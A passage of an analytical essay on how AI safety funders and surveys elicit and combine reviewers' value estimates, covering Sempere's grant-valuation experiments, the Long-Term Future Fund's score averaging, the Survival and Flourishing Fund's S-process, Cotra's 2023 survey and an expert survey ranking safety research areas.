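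The values remained imprecise after Moss pooled the six raters' estimates. The combined 95% interval for Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the Goodhart paper, which served as the unit. The interval from Leech's estimates alone ran from about 135 to 150,000. Moss suspects that the model gets the uncertainty wrong because it treats every document as equally hard to judge and does not account for raters having different ideas of counterfactual value.

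### Nine AI safety grants

The second experiment was closer to a funder's problem. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere asked six people to value nine grants from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. He chose friends and colleagues who knew something about AI safety and the foundation's work, four of whom had taken part in the first experiment. This time he defined value as the difference the grant made, so a grant to an excellent project might be worth little if the project would have found the money elsewhere.

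Each participant first valued the grants in two ways, with the pairwise app and with a tree of comparisons. The app now accepted 90% intervals, such as "A is 10 to 100 times as valuable as B". For the tree, participants grouped similar grants, compared each one with a reference grant from its group, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, a larger item. The top of the tree was the reduction in existential risk, and one participant estimated that a year of Christiano's work reduced this risk by 0.03%.

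Five people completed both methods. The last column shows how many of them gave a grant two 90% intervals that did not overlap.

| Grant | Amount | Raters whose intervals did not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford University, global politics of AI | $429,770 | 2 of 5 |
| Scholarships for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | about $159,000 | 2 of 5 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retraining programme | $150,000 | 2 of 5 |
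| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 | 2 of 5 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | $1,135,000 | 1 of 5 |
| Ought, general support | $525,000 | 3 of 5 |
| Stanford University, machine learning security | $100,000 | 4 of 5 |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | 2 of 5 |
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | 1 of 5 |

The scholarship amount comes from Open Philanthropy's *AI Scholarships* and is approximate because tuition fees and exchange rates could change.

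The two estimates a person gave overlapped in 26 of 45 pairs, so Sempere's statement that they did not tend to overlap is slightly too strong. But 19 pairs did not overlap, when only about one should have failed to if the intervals were accurate and the two methods had independent, equally large errors. Six of the 19 came from one person and only one from another, so some people were much more consistent than others.

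Estimates given as intervals also contradicted each other within a single method. Jaime Sevilla put the Oxford grant, which supported the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), at 20 to 50 times the value of the fellowship, and the fellowship at 10 to 20 times the value of the AI Impacts grant. These estimates imply that the GovAI grant was worth at least 200 times as much as the AI Impacts grant, but when he compared the two directly, he answered 20 to 100. His notes suggest this was because he considered whether GovAI could have found the money elsewhere when comparing it with the fellowship, but how much work it did and how neglected its topic was when comparing it with AI Impacts.

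Participants then saw their two sets of estimates side by side and gave a best guess. One participant assigned 71% of the total value to the GovAI grant, 3.3 times as much as to the scholarships, which ranked second. About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour and estimated their value again, this time by dividing roughly 100 points among the grants.

Many participants attributed most of the value to one grant and thought several others were nearly worthless. They also disagreed about how far a grant could have negative value, which for an AI safety grant could mean increasing the risk. The pairwise app handled such grants badly because a harmful grant has no meaningful "times as valuable" ratio to a helpful one. The geometric mean Sempere used also breaks down when some estimates are negative. Moss's model has the same limitation, because negative numbers have no ordinary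 logarithm. A funder would therefore have to ask separately whether a project could do harm.

### Why the final estimates agreed

After the discussion, the participants' estimates mostly overlapped. For the GovAI grant, five of the six final intervals (−16 to 54, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, 41 to 124 and 48 to 90) shared the range from 48 to 54, so the overlap didn't depend on the sixth, which ran from 0.1 to 1000 and would overlap with almost any positive estimate. But participants could still disagree substantially when their intervals overlapped. The one who answered −16 to 54 thought the grant might have done harm, while the one who answered 48 to 90 was confident that it was worth about half of the total or more.

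Dividing 100 points among the grants also hid disagreement about their total effect. Two people can both give GovAI 70 points when one believes that the nine grants together reduced existential risk by 1% and the other believes they reduced it by 0.001%. The tree could have revealed this disagreement, since it ended in a percentage of existential risk. It is also hard to say how much the discussion changed people's estimates, because Sempere had averages from before it and medians from after it.

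Some of the agreement may have come from participants sharing facts. Someone who learned that a programme had closed, or that its fellows had published relevant research, had a good reason to change an estimate. Sempere also mentions social pressure, and notes that even deference could help if the group deferred to whoever knew most about each grant. He regards the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, partly because of Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. But the theorem doesn't imply that people who agree have reasoned well, or that their shared assumptions are true.

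Sempere also gave all the participants the same summaries of the grants, and some complained that these contained opinions. He was not very worried, because he thought anchoring on an accurate summary does no harm, much as a forecaster may reasonably start from a base rate. Eli Lifland, commenting on a draft, replied that Sempere would naturally consider the summaries accurate, since the opinions in them were his own. Lifland's objection seems right. If a summary overrated a grant, all six estimates could be too high, and neither the overlap nor the discussion would reveal it.

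Sempere suggests checking the result with a separate group. This matters because discussion in the Wisconsin medical grant panels brought reviewers on the same panel much closer to agreement but did not make separate panels agree with each other. Nobody seems to have run such a check on these nine grants.

### Three estimates for one organisation

In the same write-up, Sempere tried to estimate GovAI's effect on existential risk directly by multiplying the probabilities of the steps through which it might help. These steps involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He calculated this first with single numbers and then with 90% intervals.

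| Step | Single number | Interval | Average of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9% |
| If so, it happens in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| If so, the company DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
| GovAI's addition to the chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |

Sempere gives 0.081% for the first calculation and 0.52% for the second, and says that differences of about an order of magnitude shouldn't be surprising. A few lines later, he gives the figure as 0.72%.

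Neither of the first two results matches its inputs. The single numbers multiply to 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 0.162%. The published 0.081% is exactly half of that, and would result from also multiplying by the initial 50% chance that AGI goes well. But the 5 points are already the difference between 50% and 55%, so the calculation should not include the 50% again. The intervals give an average of about 0.052%, a tenth of the published 0.52%, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. The second result had to be lower than the first, because none of the four averages is higher than the single number it replaced.

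With the arithmetic corrected, the estimate falls by a factor of three instead of rising by a factor of six. Most of the fall comes from the last step, where Sempere noted that he had changed his mind while writing down the interval. His judgment did vary within a single piece of work, but most of the apparent variation was miscalculation. A fund that asks its advisers for such numbers should also ask for the steps, so it can check them.

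The errors probably make no difference to whether GovAI deserved support. Sempere cites an estimate by Zhang that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01%. At that price, even a 0.052% reduction would be worth at least $520 million, far more than GovAI's budget. A much bigger uncertainty is whether GovAI added several points to the chance that AGI goes well. Sempere based that figure mainly on GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, having taken a senior strategy post at DeepMind, and thought a better estimate could be below 0.5 points or above 5. Lifland considered the calculation too optimistic and thought it left out GovAI's main contribution, bringing more people into the field.

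### Agreement on rank and agreement on size

People can agree on how to rank things and still disagree widely about the numbers. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) found this in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, an Exxon-funded study of 899 Texans eligible for jury service. Participants read about companies whose products had injured someone. Some rated how severely to punish the company, from 0 to 6, while others chose a sum in dollars. The researchers then drew random groups of 12 to simulate juries and took each group's median answer as its verdict. Across 28 versions of the cases, the verdicts of two sets of juries correlated at 0.89 on severity but only 0.42 on dollars.

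Sunstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a modulus, an agreed reference value that defines what a score of 100, for instance, means. Without one, one person may rate the loudness of two sounds at 200 and 500 while another rates them at 10 and 25. The ratio is 2.5 for both people, but the first person's numbers are 20 times as high.

The lack of a shared reference value cannot explain the disagreement in Sempere's first experiment, because his raters gave ratios, which need no common unit. If they had differed only in their units, their ratios between the best document and the worst would have matched, but Moorhouse's was about 130,000 and Leech's about 4 trillion. Giving advisers a reference grant worth 100 points would therefore remove only some of the disagreement.

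Sunstein and colleagues accept in a footnote that real jury awards look fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, but they add that plaintiffs receive and defendants pay dollars, not log dollars. Funders also spend dollars, which is another reason to be cautious about Moss's coefficient of 0.70.

If every project costs the same, a fund can often rely on a ranking alone, funding projects from the top until the money runs out. If costs differ, it also needs to estimate how much each project is worth. In a hypothetical case where a fund has $1 million, project A costs all of it, and projects B and C cost half each, the fund needs to know whether A is worth more than B and C combined.

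| | A ($1 million) | B ($500,000) | C ($500,000) | Best use of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B and C, worth 5 together |
| Rater 2 | 100 | 10 | 1 | A, worth 100 |

Both raters put A first, B second and C third, so their rank correlation is perfect, but they would spend the money on entirely different projects. Averaging their values would be unfair. A would average 52 and the other two 8 together, almost entirely because Rater 2 uses larger numbers. In reply to a comment on his first experiment, Sempere said he had begun converting each person's values into shares of a total, which gives everyone equal weight. A would still come first here, with 67%, because Rater 2 also sees bigger differences between the projects.

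The GovAI grant made up about 10% of the money in the nine grants. The participant who gave it 71% of the value implied that a dollar spent on it did 21 times as much good as the average dollar spent on the other eight. Someone else could also rank it first but give it only 25% of the value, which would imply that a dollar spent on it did about three times as much good. The first person might well have wanted Open Philanthropy to drop most of the other grants and look for more like GovAI, while the second might have kept most of them.

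The size of the gap between two estimates also determines how far a fund can trust their order. *My cost effectiveness unit* (2026), by an adviser to AI safety donors, gives a method for calculating this when each estimate is the product of several uncertain numbers. Suppose there are four numbers, and the adviser thinks each has a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the truth. If one project then looks 2.1 times as good as another, there is a 75% chance that it is better. If the factor is 3 instead of 1.3, the project has to look 22 times as good for the same confidence. The adviser believes that most people's estimates reflect their errors more than real differences between projects, but claims to be better at estimating than most. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because some of the key numbers are unpublished.

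With intervals as wide as Sempere's for GovAI, one organisation would have to look 5.6 times as good as another to reach 75%. A smaller factor is enough if the two estimates share some uncertainties. For example, if both organisations depend equally on DeepMind building AGI in Britain before 2030, the first three steps cancel and the factor falls to 3.8. This is why the adviser recommends comparing similar projects directly where possible. *Relative value functions* describes a way to record such comparisons in a table of ratios, where similar projects can keep narrow intervals even if their value in any common unit is very uncertain. The table would help less in choosing between interpretability and a capability evaluation, because they would reduce risk in different ways and only a few of the steps would cancel.

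## How funders of AI safety work treat reviewers who disagree

Sempere's participants estimated the value of grants that Open Philanthropy had already made. A fund has to judge a grant before making it, and if its advisers disagree, it needs a rule for combining their opinions into one decision. Two funds that support a lot of AI safety work have chosen very different rules. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, has averaged its managers' scores for each application and funded those whose average exceeded a threshold. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, lets each adviser direct part of the money.

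Suppose five advisers score two projects on the Long-Term Future Fund's scale, which runs from −5 to +5.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 1, 0, 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Above the 2023 threshold of 2.9? | yes | no |
| Highest score | 3 | 5 |

A funder that averages the five advisers' judgments funds only A. A funder that follows the most enthusiastic adviser puts B first, although two of the five see no value in B.

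### An average and a threshold

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager takes the lead on an application, assesses its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gives it a score. Other managers may then score it too. The average score needed for a grant was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that. Over this period, the fund was getting more and better applications while donations fell. An application with an average of at least 2.0 but below 2.5 would have received a grant in October 2022 but not in December. The fund does not seem to have published a later threshold.

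The managers mainly try to judge whether an application would clear the threshold, not how cost-effective it is, so they take less care over scores far from it. This saves time but can distort the average. If three managers give 2, 2 and 5, the average is 3.0 and the fund approves the grant. If the third gives 4 instead, the average is 2.67 and the fund rejects it. Yet the third manager may have seen no difference between a 4 and a 5, since both mean a clear yes. An intraclass correlation based on these scores would be hard to interpret for the same reason, so kappa for the approve-or-reject decision would be a fairer measure of agreement.

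Very low scores have a large effect under this rule. With five managers and a threshold of 2.9, the scores have to total more than 14.5. If one manager gives −5, the other four must average almost 4.9, and if two managers give −5, the grant fails however the others score it. Under the old threshold of 2.0, the other four needed to average just over 3.75 after one −5. By raising its threshold when money ran short, the fund also gave each objector more power, perhaps without meaning to.

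Averaging removes error best when managers score independently, and they may not. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) uses the same scale, with a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, the lead manager writes an assessment, and the fund invites the other managers to read it before they score. The Long-Term Future Fund may well have done the same, since the ARM Fund's managers describe one of the older fund's early grants as their own team's work. But in its 2023 account, the older fund mentions only that the other managers score afterwards.

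Project B shows what this could do. Suppose its lead manager is one of the two who like it, and the other four move halfway from their own scores towards the lead's 5. The average rises from 2.2 to 3.6 and the fund approves the project. Even a shift of just over a quarter of the way would be enough for approval. If the lead is instead one of the two who gave it 0, moving halfway lowers the average to 1.1. The decision then depends on which manager happens to be the lead, and in both cases the scores look more consistent than the managers' own opinions. The lead may have found out something the others should know, which is a good reason to let them read the assessment, but the fund can't then treat the five scores as independent.

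Many applications to the Long-Term Future Fund never received five scores. By 2023, most of the fund's managers worked for it only a few hours a week, and by default one manager examined each application and the chair took a second look. For these grants, the choice of manager mattered more than the rule for combining opinions.

The fund avoided the extreme selectivity that made the choice of conference talks so arbitrary. From January 2022 to April 2023, it accepted 50.0% of the applications that passed an initial screening, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. If two managers each approve half of the applications, and their judgments correlate at 0.3, as grant reviewers' often do, the second would approve about 60% of the applications that the first approved. The figure would be 70% for two panels as consistent as the 2021 NeurIPS committees and 50% for coin tosses. Under these assumptions,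 a manager working alone does only modestly better than chance.

### Letting each adviser direct money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its advisers recommenders and its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Its 2025 round had 12 recommenders, with six in the main track and three each in the freedom and fairness tracks (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). About $29 million of the $34.33 million it recommended went to AI (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025).

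One recommender, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, writes that the core of the process has stayed the same since 2021, apart from a new preliminary round. It works roughly as follows:

1. Tallinn picks the recommenders, partly at random, and aims for a variety of perspectives.
2. Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest. Someone with a conflict can answer questions about an applicant but can't direct money to it.
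3. For each applicant, each recommender draws a curve of how much good the next dollar would do. Three settings determine the curve in the original version: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the decline in between.
4. The recommenders meet several times. Software points out large disagreements, and they can revise their curves until the last meeting.
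5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which express how valuable he thinks it is to defer to each one.
6. A program gives the recommenders turns. On each turn it assigns a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, given what the applicant has already received.
7. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

This procedure can be applied to projects A and B by treating each score as the value of the first dollar and assuming that every curve falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000. Each of the five recommenders has $20,000 to give. The three who prefer A give it a total of $60,000, and the two who gave B a 5 give it a total of $40,000. The two zeros don't count against B here, though they were enough to keep it from being funded when the scores were averaged.

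B still gets less than A, because its two supporters control only two-fifths of the money. If Tallinn trusted them more and let each direct $30,000, the projects would receive the same amount. In the S-process, a recommender who thinks a project is a thousand times better than the alternatives can put their entire budget into it, but can't spend anyone else's. This avoids a problem in Sempere's experiments, where raters who used larger numbers could dominate a plain average.

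Unlike a single score, the curves also let recommenders disagree about how much money a project could use. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to a project at 5 and stops when the next dollar is worth 2, because other applicants then look better. If the recommender believes the project could use at most $100,000, a straight-line curve gives it $60,000. If the recommender believes it could use $200,000, it gets $120,000. Two recommenders can therefore agree that the work is excellent and recommend very different sums. Applicants also have a reason to present ambitious budgets, whether or not they need them.

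The 2025 round compromised between the two rules by adding a thirteenth, simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender. It averaged everyone's curves with equal weight, took its own turns, and directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

### When enthusiasm is evidence

The fund openly prefers projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that all of them find acceptable. Whether this is the right preference depends on why the recommenders disagree.

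If disagreement is mostly error, averaging reviewers' scores is better than taking the highest one. With a single-rater reliability of 0.34, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an average of five scores a reliability of 0.72. The highest of the five has a reliability of about 0.54, assuming errors follow a bell curve, which is about what a fund would get by averaging two raters. The highest score is also too high on average, because it tends to come from whoever made the largest error in the project's favour. That reviewer may have missed a flaw that the others noticed, as happened in some split decisions at NeurIPS in 2021.

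The argument for following enthusiasts is strongest when projects differ enormously in value. Averaging scores treats the step from 3 to 5 as no bigger than the step from 0 to 2. Suppose instead that each extra point triples the good a project does. If a 0 stands for 1 unit of good, a 3 stands for 27 and a 5 for 243. Project A is worth 27. Project B, if each adviser is equally likely to be right about it, is worth (243 + 243 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 5, or about 98. B is worth more than A whenever each point adds more than about 35% to the value, far less than the gaps of several orders of magnitude that Sempere's raters reported.

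A fund could get much of this benefit by averaging estimated values instead of scores. But those estimates may be very unreliable, in which case the largest error would determine where the money goes. Giving each adviser a budget limits how much money one adviser's error can misdirect.

A recommender who has worked on a neglected method may see why it could succeed, while four generalists reasonably give it a 1. A fund that averaged the scores would reject nearly every such project. But that recommender is also the most likely to overrate the method, and the fund can't tell from a score alone whether it reflects insight or overrating. The S-process relies on its meetings and on Tallinn's opinion of the recommenders to judge which it is.

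A fund that follows its most enthusiastic reviewers also spends more. One participant in the 2021 round thought that any recommender given the whole $9.6 million would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they found uses for nearly all of it, since each could fund projects that the others would not have funded. The extra spending is useful if good projects are going unnoticed, but wasteful if somebody has simply overrated the additional projects. Money was scarcer relative to opportunities by 2026, when Mowshowitz wanted his choices to receive far more than the round could provide.

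Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh ranked past applications by average score in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 account, but they warn that the ranking probably doesn't represent any individual manager's views very well. A project could rank first because nobody objects to it, even if no manager thinks it is the best use of the money.

### Why the 2025 grants do not measure agreement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published how much money each track directed to each organisation, and at first sight the tracks appear to disagree almost completely. These are some of the larger recommendations, in thousands of dollars:

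| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,245 | 26 | 0 | 40 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| PIBBSS, a research organisation | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 |

Across all 88 recommendations, the amounts from the main and freedom tracks correlate at only 0.03, and 33 of the 88 received money from just one of the three tracks. These figures don't show that the recommenders agreed no better than chance, though someone used to reading peer-review studies might interpret them that way.

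When recommenders take turns allocating money, a small difference of opinion can look like a complete one. Suppose one recommender values the first dollar to project X at 10 and to project Y at 9, while another values X at 9 and Y at 10. Each has $50,000 to give, and both projects could use $100,000. The first recommender gives everything to X and the second gives everything to Y, because each one's favourite is still slightly ahead on every turn. Their spending doesn't overlap, even though their valuations differ by about 10%.

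The synthetic mean is just as easy to misread. In the example with projects A and B, it would give all of its $20,000 to A if it were the only participant. As a sixth participant taking turns with the others, it would give A about $10,500 and then switch to B, because the others would already have funded A's best opportunities. FAR AI's $676,000 may therefore mean that the average recommender liked it, or that the average recommender liked several organisations and FAR AI still had room for more funding. FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI had also accepted much of their funding as matching pledges, which depend on gifts from other donors, and the program gave applicants a boost for doing so.

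Two of the six recommenders in the main track, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The conflict-of-interest rule barred them from directing money to it, so the $46,000 it received from their track reflects at most the other four recommenders' curves.

The list also leaves out applicants who received nothing, so it can't show this, but the recommenders may have agreed mostly about which applications to reject, as the NeurIPS committees and TERRA's volunteers did with papers. However, the recommenders had talked to one another before settling their curves, which probably increased agreement.

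The recommenders directed very unequal amounts of money. The fund had planned $2 million to $4 million for each of the freedom and fairness tracks. The three freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million each, and the three fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million, or $0.6 million each. Main-track recommenders directed about $2.5 million each. Tallinn's choice of whom to trust presumably accounts for much of the gap, along with the recommenders' own willingness to spend. His judgment of the 12 recommenders therefore largely determined how their disagreement about projects was resolved.

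Recommenders who thought a grant was a mistake could say so in public but couldn't stop it. At least two of them disowned the $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, and one disowned a $30,000 recommendation for Zig Zag Technology.

### A vote on harm

Letting one enthusiast proceed is riskier when a project might do damage. If any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the benefits, so the group acts too often. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse.

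The problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose 12 funders consider a harmful project, each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If the project needed approval from a majority of the 12, the chance would be about 1 in 20,000. A majority vote therefore protects very well against independent mistakes, but not against a mistake that most of the voters share.

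The ARM Fund tries to screen out projects with a high chance of serious harm, and particularly worries about work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe. The Long-Term Future Fund's policy is never to fund work it expects to be harmful on balance, however much money it has. These policies help only if the fund managers recognise the harm, and another funder can still pay for a project they refuse.

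Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy took the vote seriously in 2023. She wanted to invite proposals for research that measures what language models and systems built from them can do in the real world. Better measurements might persuade people that dangerous systems were close, and would let companies and governments tie precautions to what a model could do. They might also attract investors and help developers improve their models faster. Cotra expected the research to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer, but thought the benefits outweighed this.

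She sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. It came with a one-page discussion of the risks and benefits and a four-page description of the research she hoped to fund. She wanted to know whether a majority of informed people would prefer her not to go ahead. Thirty replied:

| Overall view of the plan | Respondents |
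|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Open Philanthropy went ahead and published the invitation as two separate calls.

Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had opposed the plan, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. The result depends more on whom Cotra asked. She tried to include academics, staff of AI companies, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She also invited respondents to suggest people or schools of thought she had missed, but none did. Still, there is no register of people qualified to judge existential risk from AI, and someone who thinks that most of the field does more harm than good might have drawn up a very different list.

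The 30 answers were also not independent of one another. The 25 respondents who rated the independence of their view at 4 or 5 out of 5 had all read a case written by the person who wanted to launch the calls, much as Sempere's participants had all read his summaries. Many respondents also belonged to the same small community. Three of the 17 who agreed to be named, Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Oliver Habryka, had been managers of the Long-Term Future Fund. Another, Paul Christiano, was married to Cotra and headed the parent organisation of a group whose evaluations she cited as a model. She ruled that the group could not apply.

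Respondents were also more hesitant than the 25 favourable answers suggest. Asked for their first instinct, 11 of the 30 said they were torn or found the matter complicated. Even "positive" didn't have to mean much confidence, because the survey defined it as being as sure as the respondent ever gets on disputed questions of AI strategy, which for some people could be 55%. Cotra sensibly allowed for differences in how people express confidence, but as a result the 11 "positive" answers can't be turned into a probability.

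The written comments show that people who gave similar answers were answering somewhat different questions. Daniel Kokotajlo was positive, but thought there was about an even chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time, a consideration the question had told him to ignore. Habryka leaned positive provided the money went to small experiments. He thought spending $5 million to train a model on a large range of games would be bad, but fine-tuning runs below $1 million were probably good. Nate Soares had no idea. He feared that evaluations would miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do if they did reveal dangerous capabilities. He and Kokotajlo may have disagreed much more about what anyone would do with the findings than about what the research would find.

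Only one person in 30 leaned against the plan in the survey, and if "positive" and "leaning positive" count as the same answer, two randomly chosen respondents agree 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that experts can agree about existential risk, because the respondents might have been equally favourable to any proposal from a respected funder. Judgments of a single plan can't yield a reliability coefficient, any more than reviews of a single paper can.

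Fleiss's kappa, a common version of kappa for more than two raters, estimates the chance baseline from how often each answer occurs. Here it is −0.03, and it would be the same if the 30 people had split 15 to 15 or 29 to 1, because for a single item with n raters it always equals −1/(n − 1) unless they are unanimous. Cotra could have measured reliability by asking the same people about ten plans, including a few that she expected them to dislike, but a single question was enough for the decision she faced.

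### The 2026 rounds and what remains private

Funders acknowledge that another panel might decide differently. In its 2026 guidance, the Survival and Flourishing Fund tells past applicants that its recommenders change from round to round, so a new application will probably reach different people, who may have different opinions. The fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million that year, again through six main recommenders and three in each of the two special tracks, with further rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

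Those recommenders had little time for each project. Mowshowitz reports that they faced over 200 applications, even after the preliminary round, and that the fund expects each recommender to spend about 30 hours, including meetings. That is about nine minutes per application if spread evenly. He spent longer than 30 hours, sometimes several times as long in past rounds, and still felt short of time. Some disagreement in such a round must come from recommenders having read different applications. Another recommender's personal guess, in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), is that the grants achieve more than half the good that a better system could achieve with the same budget.

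A new platform described in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) takes the S-process further in the same direction by inviting any number of funders and evaluators to state the order in which they would spend money. Funders can rank evaluators as well as projects, and participants who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if funders with $3 million and $1 million each want a project to receive $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000. If the second funder thinks the project is useless, it cannot reduce the grant, and the first funder pays the full $100,000.

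Habryka gives funders no way to block one another's grants, because he wants people with sharply opposed worldviews to be able to share one platform. This makes sense for projects that are at worst a waste of money. For dangerous projects, the only protection against the unilateralist's curse is that participants can read one another's evaluations and try to talk a funder out of a mistake.

The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund each planned to put about $2 million into the first round, whose grants the platform had decided by November 2026. Both could rank proposals using their existing procedures. Averaging reviewers' judgments may therefore still determine what each fund supports, even though the platform as a whole supports whatever any funder is willing to pay for.

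The funds have published mostly anecdotes about their disagreements. The Long-Term Future Fund disclosed in 2023 that some of its managers and advisers would make no biosecurity grants if it had only $100,000 to spend. Zhang also described a common kind of borderline application, in which a well-known researcher is excited about a student's project but the fund's managers are not. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders publish the first and last versions of their own curves, as long as they protect applicants' privacy and the identities of colleagues who want to stay anonymous. Three of the 12 recommenders in 2025 chose anonymity.

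A reliability study would need individual scores for whole sets of applications, which seem to remain largely private. The first versions of the S-process curves would be the most useful, since recommenders draw them before the main discussions. Lightcone Commons shows each evaluator's ranking to the other participants by default, so its users could compare many experts' rankings of the same projects. But evaluators can read one another's rankings before they settle their own, and they may skip any application outside their field. They also earn 2% of the money funders direct through them, so they have a financial reason to care what funders think of their rankings.

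## A survey of 53 specialists on 105 research areas

The funds keep most of their scores for individual projects private, but one set of ratings of whole research areas is public. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists which kinds of technical research on AI safety and security deserved more money, and published the results as *Expert Survey*. A fund could use such a ranking to decide what kinds of proposals to invite.

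The survey covered 105 research areas in 20 categories. The team invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written papers the team considered good examples of work in each area, but only 53 took part. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, rated the areas within them and could skip any they didn't know well. This produced 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area.

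Respondents rated their agreement with two claims about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance claim was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The tractability claim was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

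### Severe harm and existential risk

The survey defined severe harm as "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact". O'Brien and colleagues chose concrete thresholds that people from different backgrounds could use. A single plane crash or large cyberattack could meet this definition, so research could be rated 5 for importance without making extinction any less likely. Respondents who worry mostly about extinction may have answered with extinction in mind, although the question did not require this.

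The two goals can lead to opposite rankings. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI causes a disaster of at least this size, including a 1% chance of extinction. Research that halved the chance of extinction but did nothing about smaller disasters would lower the total from 40% to 39.5%. Research that prevented a quarter of the smaller disasters would lower it to about 30%. By the survey's definition, the second project is about 20 times as valuable, although it has no effect on extinction.

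The scale has no rating for harmful research either. A respondent who thought an area increased risk could rate it no lower than 1, which still contributes to a positive promise score. One respondent worried that work on forecasting new capabilities, which ranked first, would also help developers make models more capable, which could cancel out the safety benefit.

Multiplying an area's average importance and tractability scores doesn't give its expected benefit. The importance question was conditional on somebody solving the core problems, while the tractability question was only about progress. An area can therefore score well on both if $10 million would pay for good first steps, even if nobody will ever solve its core problems.

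### First place with three ratings

These are the six highest-ranked areas:

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
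| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyberattack capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting had answered 4 instead of 5, its promise score would have dropped to 19.83 and its rank to third. An answer of 3 would have put it sixth. At least one person rated its tractability but not its importance, and if that person had rated its importance 4, weapons tests would have come first. Single ratings affect the score for detecting hidden capabilities much less. If one of its 16 importance raters had answered one point lower, its score would have dropped by only 0.27.

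The standard error of an average estimates how much it would typically change if similar raters had answered instead. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the promise score has a standard error of about 0.8 for detecting hidden capabilities and at least 2.1 for weapons tests. The standard error for weapons tests is larger than the gap between second place and eighth. All three raters gave the same answer for the importance of forecasting, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, but three answers are too few to make the average certain.

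Small groups of raters also produce more extreme averages. Eight areas had only three importance ratings, and all eight were in the top 12 or bottom nine of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank. Some of these extreme averages may be accurate, since four of the areas at the bottom concern the theory of deep learning, which may do little to prevent disasters. But a fund that just picked the top-ranked areas would tend to pick ones that few people had rated.

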